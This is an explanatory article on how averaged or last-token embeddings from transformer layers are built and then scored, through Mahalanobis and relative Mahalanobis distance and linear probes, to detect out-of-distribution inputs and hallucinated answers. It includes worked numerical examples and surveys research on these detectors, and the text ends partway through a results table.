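# Sentence embeddings from transformer layers as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs and hallucinations

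## What are sentence embeddings, and what are they used to detect?

A sentence embedding is a single vector (an ordered list of numbers) that represents a whole piece of text. Despite the name, the text can be a phrase, a news article or a chatbot's answer. Texts with related content tend to have nearby vectors, so embeddings are useful for search and for grouping documents by topic. Researchers also use them to detect possible failures of language models. An input whose vector lies far from those of the model's training texts may be of a kind that the model handles badly, and flagging such inputs is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The vectors of false answers may also differ systematically from those of true ones, and hallucination detection tries to exploit that difference. Both tasks can use the same vector, which is computed from the values a transformer produces as it processes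 a text. Transformers are the type of neural network behind almost all current language models.

### From a sentence to an array of numbers

A tokenizer first splits a sentence into tokens, the words or pieces of words on which the model operates. "The bank eroded" becomes three tokens if the tokenizer keeps each word whole. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, called its input embedding, in a table set during training. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from the vectors at other positions into each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. The output vectors have the same length as the input vectors, so the next layer can repeat the procedure.

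A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that the layer produces for that token. A language model turns the hidden states of its final layer into probabilities for the next token. The layers between the input embeddings and the final layer are called intermediate layers. The model doesn't normally output their hidden states, but anyone who runs it on their own hardware can save them.

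Even three tokens produce a lot of vectors. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of hallucination in mixed Hindi and English, counts 33 vectors per token in the models Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and 29 in Qwen2.5-7B, with the input embedding included. "The bank eroded" would therefore yield 99 vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, each of them thousands of numbers long. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, write the whole collection as a three-way array

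$$H \in \mathbb{R}^{L \times T \times D},$$

with $L$ layers, $T$ tokens and $D$ features, where a feature is one coordinate of a hidden state.

A detector can hardly use this array directly, for three reasons given in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026). The array is so large that a detector trained on all of it would need far more labelled examples to avoid overfitting (learning accidental patterns in its training set). $T$ varies between answers, so their arrays do not line up. $L$ and $D$ vary between models, so a detector is hard to transfer from one model to another. Choosing one layer and reducing its tokens to one vector deals with the size and the varying length, but does not make transfer between models easier.

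### Encoders and decoders

The hidden state of "bank" depends on which positions the token can attend to. In an encoder such as BERT, every token can attend to every other token, so the word "eroded" affects the vector for "bank" and can push it towards the riverside meaning.

In a decoder, the design behind chatbots, a causal mask blocks attention to later positions. The hidden state of "bank" therefore depends only on "The" and "bank", and is the same in "The bank eroded" as in "The bank merged". Decoders use this mask because they generate text one token at a time, and when they predict a token, the later ones do not exist yet. Some translation and summarization systems combine an encoder for the input text with a decoder for the output.

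An encoder computes all its token vectors from the same context, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the vectors are comparable. Averaging a decoder's token vectors mixes unequal amounts of context, because the first token's vector reflects only that token while the last token's vector reflects the entire text.

### One vector from many

Mean pooling is the plain average of the hidden states at one layer. For layer $\ell$ and a text of $T$ tokens,

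$$\bar{h}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^{(\ell)}.$$

Suppose hidden states had only two features, and that at some layer the vectors for "The", "bank" and "eroded" were (1, 4), (3, 1) and (5, 1). The first feature averages (1 + 3 + 5)/3 = 3 and the second averages (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2, so the mean-pooled embedding is (3, 2). A text of three thousand tokens would also be reduced to two numbers. Many different texts can therefore share an embedding. For example, three tokens that all had the vector (3, 2) would give the same embedding as these three, whose vectors are quite spread out.

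The main alternative is the last-token embedding, which is the hidden state of the final token, here (5, 1). It discards the vectors of "The" and "bank", but in a decoder this loses less information than it seems to, because the final hidden state can include information from all the tokens before it. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives this as the reason why reading the last generated token is common.

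Researchers also have to choose which text to embed. A decoder processes a question and its answer as one sequence, so they can pool over the question, the answer or both. The study of mixed Hindi and English instead uses the vectors of single tokens, one at the end of the prompt and one at the end of the answer. The first vector can at best show that an error is likely, while the second summarizes text that already includes any error the model made.

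### Unfamiliar inputs and false answers

A text is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as some reference data, usually a model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a text $x$ as OOD when $p_{\text{ID}}(x) < \epsilon$, where $p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under the reference distribution and $\epsilon$ is a small threshold. The paper's example is a cooking recipe given to a model trained to summarize news.

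Nobody knows the true $p_{\text{ID}}$ for real text, so experimenters use datasets in place of distributions. They treat unused examples from the training dataset as ID and examples from another dataset as OOD. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) did this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* with a summarizer trained on BBC articles. They counted news from other publishers as a near shift, since it closely resembles the reference data, and Reddit stories and casual dialogues as a far shift. They checked the grouping by measuring how many short word sequences each dataset shares with the BBC articles. The reference distribution is much harder to identify for a general-purpose chatbot. Hofmann and colleagues cite proprietary training data and training in several phases as reasons, and they are surely right that "OOD" becomes ambiguous there.

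Hallucination, in the broad sense, is generated content that is false or that the given source does not support. Some definitions are narrower. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods, and notes that others use it for output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. The same answer can be a hallucination under one definition but not another. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the text supplied to the model gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the source. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, does not count an answer as a hallucination if it matches the training data but has since gone out of date, although a user would call it wrong. A detector's measured accuracy therefore always depends on the rule used to label hallucinations, and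 *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks in general.

OOD describes the input and hallucination describes the answer, so there are four combinations. The experiment by Ren and colleagues covers three. Human raters scored the summaries for quality, including faithfulness to the article, with scores rescaled to run from 0.2 to 1. The fourth combination comes from Kalai and colleagues, who asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 a spelling question ten times.

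| | Correct or good answer | Wrong or bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | BBC articles, for the summarizer trained on BBC articles: average rating 0.70 | "How many Ds are in DEEPSEEK?": answers of 2 or 3, where the right answer is 1 |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A CNN/Daily Mail article about the football manager Stuart McCall: an accurate one-sentence summary, rated 0.8 | A CNN/Daily Mail article about a man who fled from police into a creek: the summary "All images are copyrighted", rated 0.2 |

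Nobody measured how familiar the spelling question was, though it seems familiar because it is short, ordinary English. Image recognition provides a clearer case. No input can be more familiar than a training example, yet Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) report in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that one of their classifiers got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong.

They then asked how many of the classifier's errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They could simulate one because they knew which dataset each image came from. In some tests, the OOD images showed kinds of object that the classifier had no label for, so every answer on them had to be wrong. Even then, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all of them on familiar images. It did worse when the OOD images were altered versions of familiar ones, and in those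 tests it also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

An unfamiliar input is still evidence of a bad answer, at least for a model trained on one narrow kind of text. In the summarization experiment, the average rating fell from 0.70 on BBC articles to 0.62 on CNN/Daily Mail, 0.45 on Reddit stories and 0.38 on dialogues. The strength of this evidence has to be measured separately for each model and task.

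### Detectors with and without labels

Some detectors need only reference data, with no examples of OOD text. This is useful because an OOD input may be unlike anything the designers thought of. Ren and colleagues, for example, fitted a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, to the embeddings of 10,000 of the BBC examples. A new text gets a high score if its embedding lies far in the tails of that distribution.

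Other detectors learn from labelled examples of both classes. The same researchers also trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to distinguish embeddings of BBC articles from embeddings of general web text. The web text stands in for the unfamiliar inputs the detector will receive later. Hofmann and colleagues warn that if those inputs differ from the stand-in, the detector may place the boundary between the classes incorrectly.

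In hallucination detection the usual labelled detector is a probe, a small classifier trained on the hidden states of a frozen model. "Frozen" means that training adjusts the probe and leaves the language model as it was. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the standard linear form. Let $u$ be the hidden state at a chosen layer and position. The probe's estimate of the probability that the answer is a hallucination is

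$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^{\top} u), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $w$ is a list of weights, one per feature, that training sets so as to fit the labels. With weights (0.5, −0.5), the last-token embedding (5, 1) from the example above gives $w^{\top}u = 2$ and a probability of about 0.88. The mean-pooled embedding (3, 2) gives 0.5 and a probability of about 0.62. In practice a researcher would train separate weights for each kind of embedding, but the same text clearly does present a probe with different evidence depending on how one pools it.

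The same logistic regression formula can be used on embeddings to detect either OOD inputs or hallucinations. The training labels identify the source of each text for OOD detection, and mark each answer as right or wrong for hallucination detection. If most of the false answers in the training set concern one subject, a probe meant to detect truth can therefore detect topic instead, without anyone noticing.

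### How to read the scores

Most detectors output a number, so evaluating one means measuring how well its numbers separate the two classes. Suppose a detector scores ten texts from 1 to 10, with higher scores for stranger texts. The five OOD texts score 10, 9, 8, 7 and 2, and the five ID texts score 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Here the positives are the five out-of-distribution (OOD) texts and the negatives are the five in-distribution (ID) texts, which gives 25 pairs. Four of the OOD texts score above all five ID texts, which accounts for 20 pairs. The fifth OOD text, which scored 2, is above only the ID text that scored 1. The OOD text therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and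 guessing gives 0.5.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives. With only five positives, that means catching all of them, so the threshold has to drop to 2. Four of the five ID texts then raise false alarms, and FPR95 is 80%. If the one positive that scored 2 had scored 6.5, FPR95 would be zero.

If ID is the positive class instead, the detector must accept every score up to 6 to accept all five ID texts, and it then also accepts one of the five OOD texts. FPR95 changes to 20%, even though the detector and the ten scores are the same. AUROC stays at 0.84 if we also reverse the direction of the score, but becomes 0.16 if we don't.

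Papers differ on which class they count as positive. Ren and colleagues count OOD texts as positive when they compute AUROC. Hofmann and colleagues set their threshold so that 95% of ID texts pass, which treats ID as positive. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* counts hallucinated answers as positive. AUROC values remain comparable despite these differences if each paper gives its positive class higher scores, but comparing FPR95 values requires checking which class each paper treated as positive.

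## Where does averaging the tokens come from?

Researchers averaged word vectors to represent sentences before transformers existed. Each word usually had one fixed vector, so "bank" had the same vector next to "eroded" as next to "merged". GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, is a well-known example. An average of such vectors ignores word order, so "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" get the same embedding. Even so, averages proved hard to beat at one task, judging how similar two sentences are in meaning.

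### Averaged word vectors

Wieting, Bansal and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Universal Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings*, compared averaging with networks that process words in order. They trained six kinds of model on about three million pairs of phrases from a database of paraphrases. The goal was a high cosine similarity between paraphrases. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For a phrase $x_1$, its paraphrase $x_2$ and a phrase $t$ from some other pair, the main term of the training loss is

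$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \cos(g(x_1), g(x_2)) + \cos(g(x_1), g(t))\big),$$

where $g(x)$ is the embedding of $x$ and $\delta$ is a margin. With a margin of 0.4, a paraphrase at 0.8 and an unrelated phrase at 0.6 give a loss of 0.2. Training then moves the vectors until the two similarities differ by at least 0.4.

In the simplest model, $g$ is a plain average, and training can change only the word vectors. The most complex model is an LSTM, a network that processes one word at a time and keeps a running memory. The two did about equally well on test phrases from the same database. The researchers then tested the models on 22 datasets of sentence pairs from other sources, such as news, image captions and web forums, and measured how well each model's similarities correlated with human ratings. On a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation, the averaging model averaged 65.7 across the datasets,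 and the two versions of the LSTM averaged 55.7 and 49.2. The paper reports a 16.5-point lead over "the best LSTM model", but that is the gap to the weaker version, and the lead over the stronger one is 10 points.

Averages of ordinary GloVe vectors score only 50.7 on the same datasets. The trained averages did well because training had shaped the word vectors to be averaged. But averaging did well only at some tasks. When Wieting and colleagues trained the same kinds of model to classify sentences as positive or negative, averaging got 83.0% right and the best LSTM got 89.2%. Word order probably matters more for that task, since a single "not" can reverse a sentence's sentiment.

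A plain average gives "the" as much weight as "eroded". Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, corrected for this by giving frequent words less weight. If $v_w$ is the vector of word $w$ and $p(w)$ is the word's frequency in a large body of text, the embedding of a sentence $s$ with $|s|$ words is

$$v_s = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{w \in s} \frac{a}{a + p(w)}\, v_w,$$

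where $a$ is a small constant. Suppose $a$ is 0.001. A word that makes up 5% of all text then gets a weight of about 0.02, while a word that occurs once in a million gets 0.999.

A second step removes what all the sentences have in common. It computes the first principal component of many sentence embeddings, which is the direction that accounts for more of them than any other. If $u$ is a unit vector in that direction, the final embedding is $v_s - u u^{\top} v_s$, which has no component along $u$. Arora and colleagues claim that their method improves even the trained vectors of Wieting and colleagues. Some of the benefit comes from the second step alone. Removing the common component from plain averages as well reduces the advantage of the weighting but doesn't eliminate it.

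The theory behind the weights assumes that words like "and" and "not" are likely to appear in any context, so they are weak evidence of a sentence's subject. Giving them less weight makes sense for comparing subjects but is poorly suited to checking facts, because "the bank has failed" and "the bank has not failed" differ only in the word "not".

### Averaging BERT's hidden states

BERT's hidden states depend on context and position, so their average depends on word order. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) reported that averaging BERT's output layer was already the most common way to get a sentence embedding from it. The main alternative was the CLS vector, the hidden state of a special first token that BERT-type models use for classification. Reimers and Gurevych knew of no study that had checked whether either method gave useful embeddings.

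They computed the cosine similarity of sentence pairs from seven datasets and correlated it with human ratings. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the average of BERT's hidden states scored 54.81 and the CLS vector scored 29.19. Both did worse than the average of GloVe vectors, which are fixed for each word and scored 61.32.

Their remedy, Sentence-BERT, is a version of BERT trained to produce comparable embeddings. During training, two copies of BERT with identical weights each process one sentence, and pooling reduces each sentence to a vector. In one form of training, which used about a million labelled pairs, a classifier receives the two vectors and their difference and predicts whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The other form adjusts BERT to bring the cosine similarity of the two vectors closer to a human rating. The first form with mean pooling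 raised the score on the seven datasets from 54.81 to 74.89.

Reimers and Gurevych also compared three ways of pooling, retraining the model ten times for each. Max pooling, the third way, keeps the largest value of each feature, so the vectors (1, 4), (3, 1) and (5, 1) from the earlier example give (5, 4). The table shows results on one of the seven datasets, the STS benchmark. The scores for untrained BERT come from the benchmark's test portion and the others from its development portion, so small differences between the columns mean little.

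| Pooling | BERT without further training | Trained on entailment and contradiction | Trained on similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 46.35 | 80.78 | 87.44 |
| CLS vector | 16.50 | 79.80 | 86.62 |
| Max | not reported | 79.07 | 69.92 |

Without further training, mean pooling beats the CLS vector by 30 points. After training, it leads by less than one point, probably because training adapts the hidden states to whichever pooling rule the model uses. Later work sometimes overstates this result. *Dual-View Distilled BERT for Sentence Embedding* (2021) cites it as showing that mean pooling is "significantly superior" to both max pooling and the CLS vector. That is true of max pooling when the model trains on similarity ratings, but the lead over the CLS vector after training is too small to support that description.

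### Why raw embeddings compare badly

Untrained BERT's averages contain useful information despite their low scores. Reimers and Gurevych also gave the same embeddings to a logistic regression on seven classification tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. BERT's averages reached a mean accuracy of 84.94%, compared with 84.66% for the CLS vector and 81.52% for GloVe. Reimers and Gurevych attribute the difference between the two tests to cosine similarity treating all features equally, whereas a classifier can learn which ones to emphasize.

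Equal treatment is harmful when embeddings crowd into a few directions, a problem called anisotropy. Suppose four sentences have the embeddings (104, 1), (104, −1), (96, 1) and (96, −1). All four point almost exactly along the first axis, so the cosine similarity of any two is above 0.999. The second feature might separate two subjects perfectly, but it is too small to change the angle much.

Su and colleagues proposed whitening as a remedy in 2021. Whitening shifts and rescales a set of embeddings so that they have a mean of zero and vary equally in every direction. In the example, whitening subtracts the mean (100, 0), then divides the first feature by its standard deviation of 4 and the second by its standard deviation of 1. The embeddings become (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first and last now have a cosine similarity of −1.

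Real features are correlated, so whitening has to rotate the data as well. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the embeddings and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. One can factor it as $\Sigma = U \Lambda U^{\top}$, where the columns of $U$ are the directions of variation and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the variance along each. The whitened version of an embedding $x$ is

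$$z = \Lambda^{-1/2} U^{\top} (x - \mu).$$

The squared length of $z$ works out as

$$\|z\|^2 = (x - \mu)^{\top} U \Lambda^{-1} U^{\top} (x - \mu) = (x - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu).$$

The last expression is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far $x$ lies from the mean in units of the data's spread. Ren and colleagues' detector uses this distance, which has whitening built in. The poor performance of raw BERT averages under cosine similarity is therefore an argument against detectors that compare raw embeddings by angle or ordinary distance, but not against detectors that use Mahalanobis distance.

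Another remedy changes which hidden states go into the average. First-last averaging combines the first layer with the last:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar{h}^{(1)} + \bar{h}^{(L)}\big).$$

*SimCSE* (2021) introduces a method of training sentence embeddings that pulls matching texts together and pushes others apart. It credits Reimers and Gurevych and a 2020 paper by Li and colleagues with showing that averaging a pre-trained model's token vectors works better than using the CLS vector, especially when the average covers both the first and last layers. One plausible reason that combining these layers helps is that the first stays close to the identity of the words, while the last is specialized for predicting tokens.

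This advantage also largely disappears with training. *Sentence Representation Learning with Generative Objective rather than Contrastive Objective* (2022) compares pooling methods in its own trained version of BERT. On the STS benchmark, the CLS vector scores 79.3, first-last averaging 78.4 and last-layer averaging 78.3. On another dataset, SICK-R, the CLS vector does slightly worse than the averages. Pooling also makes little difference in the version of *SimCSE* that trains on labelled pairs. No pooling rule is best for every model, and a rule that helps one model before training may not help another after training.

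### How the average reached the detectors

Ren and colleagues brought averaging to out-of-distribution detection in generative models. They used encoder-decoder transformers trained for summarization or translation. They averaged the encoder's final-layer hidden states over the input tokens to get one embedding, and the decoder's final-layer hidden states over the output tokens to get another. They cite no earlier work where they define these averages, but few readers would expect a citation for such a simple operation, and they test directly whether it helps to detect unfamiliar text.

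Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Volatility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, averaged the tokens at every layer to measure how an embedding changes through the model. Their definition cites two works, the paper by Ren and colleagues and *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The second uses the layer-by-layer averages to estimate whether an answer is correct, and has the same authors as the trajectory paper, without Zhuosheng Zhang.

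The Chain-of-Embedding paper in turn cites Ren and colleagues and the trajectory paper for its definition. Two papers can cite each other because authors often revise preprints after posting them. The only source outside this pair is Ren and colleagues, who give no earlier source. Neither of the 2024 papers lists *Sentence-BERT* or the work on averaged word vectors in its bibliography.

| Paper | Model | Layers averaged | Purpose | Cited for the average |
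|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Encoder-decoders trained for summarization or translation | Final | Detecting unfamiliar text | None |
| Trajectory paper | Decoders fine-tuned on arithmetic problems | All | Detecting unfamiliar mathematics problems | Ren and colleagues; Chain-of-Embedding paper |
| Chain-of-Embedding paper | Instruction-tuned decoders | All, with the input embeddings | Detecting wrong answers | Ren and colleagues; trajectory paper |

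The formula is the same in every row of the table, but almost everything else changes. Ren and colleagues did not test averages at intermediate layers or in decoder-only models, so citing their paper supports little more than the definition. Evidence for the later uses has to come from the later papers' own experiments.

In the trajectory paper, Wang and colleagues used embeddings from *SimCSE*, a model trained for similarity, to show how problems from different branches of mathematics are distributed. For the detector, they used raw averages from Llama2-7B and GPT-2-XL, which had no such training. They corrected for crowding by fitting a Gaussian at each layer and measuring Mahalanobis distance.

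The Chain-of-Embedding paper applies no such correction. It measures ordinary distances and angles between the averages at successive layers, and justifies the angle by saying that cosine similarity indicates similarity of meaning. Reimers and Gurevych had concluded that raw BERT averages were unsuitable for these measures. Their result undermines the justification, because the angle between raw averages may not reflect meaning. It doesn't refute the method itself, since they compared two texts at one layer and the method compares one text at two layers.

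### What an average can be expected to carry

The work on similarity gives good reason to think that averages carry much of a sentence's meaning, at least when training has made the vectors suitable for averaging. It gives much less reason to think so for decoders without such training. BERT is an encoder, so it should suit averaging better than a decoder does, yet its raw averages did worse than GloVe under cosine similarity. A decoder's average may still be useful to a probe or a Mahalanobis detector, as BERT's was to logistic regression, but that has to be tested.

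Even a trained embedding can struggle to capture what a sentence claims, as opposed to its topic. Reimers and Gurevych trained Sentence-BERT on pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Human raters had counted two arguments as similar only if both the claims and the reasoning matched. When the training data covered all three subjects, the correlation (×100) between the model's similarities and the ratings was 74.13. When the model was trained on two subjects and tested on the third, the correlation fell to 50.65. The correlation for an ordinary BERT that processed both arguments together fell less, from 74.84 to 57.23.

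None of these tests measures whether a sentence is true. A similarity rating compares two texts, and a false sentence can have a perfect paraphrase. Training on contradictions doesn't change this, because the label "contradiction" means that two sentences conflict but doesn't identify which of them is wrong.

Averaging can also dilute an error. If one token vector in a text of $T$ tokens changes by $\Delta$ and the others stay the same, the average changes by $\Delta / T$. In a 200-token answer, replacing the correct year with a wrong one, where each is a single token, moves the average of the input embeddings by 1/200 of the difference between the two years' vectors. At later layers, attention can spread the effect of the wrong year to other tokens, so the average may move further. Similarity scores cannot show whether it moves in a direction that marks the answer as false.

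## How does an averaged embedding become an out-of-distribution score?

A detector computes an out-of-distribution (OOD) score by measuring how far an averaged embedding lies from the embeddings of familiar texts. Ren and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, a measure borrowed from work on classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. Summaries and translations have no such classes, so the method had to change for text generation.

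### The distance in classifiers

A classifier divides a total probability of 100% among the classes it has, even when an input belongs to none of them. A network trained on cats and dogs can therefore label a picture of a house number "dog" with high confidence. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, looked at the network's features instead of its confidence. They fitted one Gaussian to each class $c$, with its own mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all the classes share. An image with features $z$ gets the distance to the nearest class as its score:

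$$\min_c\, (z - \mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z - \mu_c).$$

Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to try Gaussians. If the features $z$ are Gaussian within each class, with the same covariance for every class, the probability of each class given $z$ has exactly the form that a standard classifier's output layer computes. But a classifier can have that output layer without having Gaussian features, and Lee and colleagues claim only that the features "might" be Gaussian.

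In one test they trained a network on photographs of ten kinds of object and used images of house numbers as the OOD inputs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar images, scoring by the classifier's confidence rejected 32% of the house numbers, and scoring by distance rejected 55%. The full method rejected 96%, but it also shifts each image slightly towards its nearest class before scoring it and combines scores from several layers, neither of which Ren and colleagues do.

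Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues applied the distance to transformers that classify requests to a digital assistant (*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, 2021). One of their datasets has 150 kinds of request, called intents, plus requests that fit none of them. With RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, the distance reached an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for the classifier's confidence. They attribute this to fine-tuning, which packs the requests for each intent into a tight cluster. The average cosine similarity between a request and the mean of its own intent was 0.96, while the average similarity between the means of different intents was about 0.

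Wrong labels in the dataset caused the top errors, and others occurred because an unfamiliar request was close in meaning to a familiar one. The detector accepted "read my friend's text message", for example, because the assistant had an intent for sending text messages. Podolskiy and colleagues also describe a version that needs no labels and fits a single Gaussian to all the familiar requests. A summarizer needs this version because nobody has sorted its training articles into classes.

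### Scoring a summary or a translation

Ren and colleagues' procedure has four steps.

1. Run the reference examples through the trained encoder-decoder model, and compute the averaged input and output embeddings described in the previous section.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the input embeddings, and do the same separately for the output embeddings. The outputs at this stage are the human-written summaries or translations in the training data.
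3. Fit two more Gaussians in the same way to a broad background dataset, such as ordinary web pages. The outputs here are the model's own.
4. For a new text, compute the distance to the reference Gaussian and subtract the distance to the background Gaussian.

If the reference embeddings have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the background embeddings have $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$, the relative Mahalanobis distance of an embedding $z$ is

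$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) - (z-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

The first term is the plain Mahalanobis distance, $\mathrm{MD}(z)$. Both scores use only the final layer. The input score is available before the model generates anything, which could save the compute needed for a summary that nobody will see. The output score is available only after the model has generated the summary.

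Using the model's own outputs for the background has two advantages. Nobody has to write summaries of thousands of web pages, and the model's summaries of unfamiliar pages may contain the kinds of flaws that the detector should flag.

Suppose embeddings had two uncorrelated features. The reference embeddings have mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25, and the background embeddings have mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 4. Each distance is then the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, each divided by its feature's variance.

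| Embedding | Distance to reference | Distance to background | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4/4 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 4/0.25 = 16 | 4/4 = 1 | 15 |
| (4, 0) | 16/4 = 4 | 16/4 = 4 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1/0.25 = 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3.75 |

The embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but the second is much more unusual for the reference data because the second feature hardly varies there. The last two rows show the effect of the subtraction on two embeddings that both have a plain distance of 4. The embedding (4, 0) is just as unusual for web text in general as for the reference data, so its relative distance is 0. The embedding (0, 1) is unusual for the reference data but would be ordinary for web text.

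For a Gaussian density $p$, $-\log p(z)$ equals half the Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so half the relative distance is the log of the ratio of the background density to the reference density, plus a constant. Ren and colleagues interpret a negative score as relatively in-distribution and a positive score as OOD. Zero is only a rough boundary, because the score omits the constant. At (2, 0), for example, the relative distance is 0, but the reference density is four times the background density.

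### Why subtract the background?

The relative distance was also first developed for classifiers. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, wanted to know why the plain distance works well on far shifts but often fails on near ones. They split the distance into separate contributions from the directions in which the features vary:

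$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d},$$

where $l_d$ is the deviation from the mean along direction $d$ and $\lambda_d$ is the variance in that direction.

A network was trained on 100 kinds of object and tested on images of ten other kinds. The OOD images had larger average contributions to the distance only in the 120 directions with the most variance. In the remaining directions, familiar and OOD images had similar contributions, which made up a large part of the total and obscured the difference. Subtracting the background distance reduced these uninformative contributions almost to zero and raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. In a simulation where only one feature separated the two groups, subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 1.

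Fine-tuning can solve the same problem. With BERT embeddings of assistant requests, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.755 before fine-tuning, and the relative distance had 0.920. After fine-tuning on the intents, the plain distance scored 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. Ren, Fort and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had removed most of the variation that doesn't help separate the classes.

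Ren and colleagues first used a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, ignoring the classes, as the background. This does not work for a summarizer, because without classes the reference Gaussian is the same as the background one and the two distances always cancel. Their later paper therefore uses outside text as the background.

The subtraction can give a low score to a text that is far from the reference data. Suppose the embeddings have a single feature, with mean 0 in the reference set, mean 4 in the background set, and variance 1 in both. The relative distance is then $x^2 - (x-4)^2 = 8x - 16$. A text at $x = -10$ is ten standard deviations from the reference mean, yet it scores −96, while a text at the reference mean scores −16. The detector would accept the outlier as familiar because it is even further from the background mean. A broad background makes this less likely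 but can't rule it out.

Ren and colleagues' logistic regression, trained to separate reference text from web text, has a similar weakness. They show that if the two Gaussians have equal covariances, the relative distance is a linear function of the embedding, like the score that logistic regression learns. If the covariances differ, the relative distance can give a curved boundary.

### How many examples does the covariance need?

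Both scores require inverting a covariance matrix, which isn't always possible. The deviations of $N$ reference examples from their mean span at most $N-1$ independent directions. When $N-1$ is smaller than the number of features $D$, the estimated variance is zero in some direction, and the formula above divides by zero.

The intent dataset has about 15,000 training requests for 150 intents, or roughly 100 per intent. The hidden states of the standard version of BERT have 768 features, so a covariance matrix estimated from one intent's 100 or so requests would have no inverse. Sharing one matrix across the intents allows all 15,000 requests to contribute to the estimate.

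Shrinkage is another remedy. It mixes the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\bar{\lambda}\, I,$$

where $\bar{\lambda}$ is the average variance per feature, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two reference embeddings, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The estimated variances are 1 and 0, so the distance to the point (0, 1) is undefined. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the variances become 0.95 and 0.05, and the distance is 1/0.05 = 20. The point still counts as very strange, but the score is now finite. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 would give every direction equal weight and turn the score back into an ordinary squared distance, apart from a constant factor.

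Shrinkage also helps when the matrix has an inverse but the data are scarce. The smallest estimated variances then tend to be too small, and dividing by them exaggerates minor deviations. Ren and colleagues had plenty of data for the size of their matrix. Their translation model has 512 features, which gives the covariance matrix 131,328 distinct entries, and they estimated it from 100,000 sentence embeddings of 512 numbers each.

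Even with enough data, the estimated covariance may not suit the task. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that adjusting it improves detection with both the plain and the relative distance on near shifts between image datasets.

### Results on summaries and translations

The summarizer was a version of PEGASUS, an encoder-decoder. Ren and colleagues fitted the reference Gaussians to 10,000 BBC examples and the background Gaussians to 10,000 web documents. The main baseline was perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own output. If the model gives every token of a summary a probability of 1/4, the summary's perplexity is 4. The table shows the AUROC for separating BBC articles from each of the other datasets.

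| Score | CNN/Daily Mail (near) | Newsroom (near) | Reddit stories (far) | Forum threads (far) | Chat dialogues (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
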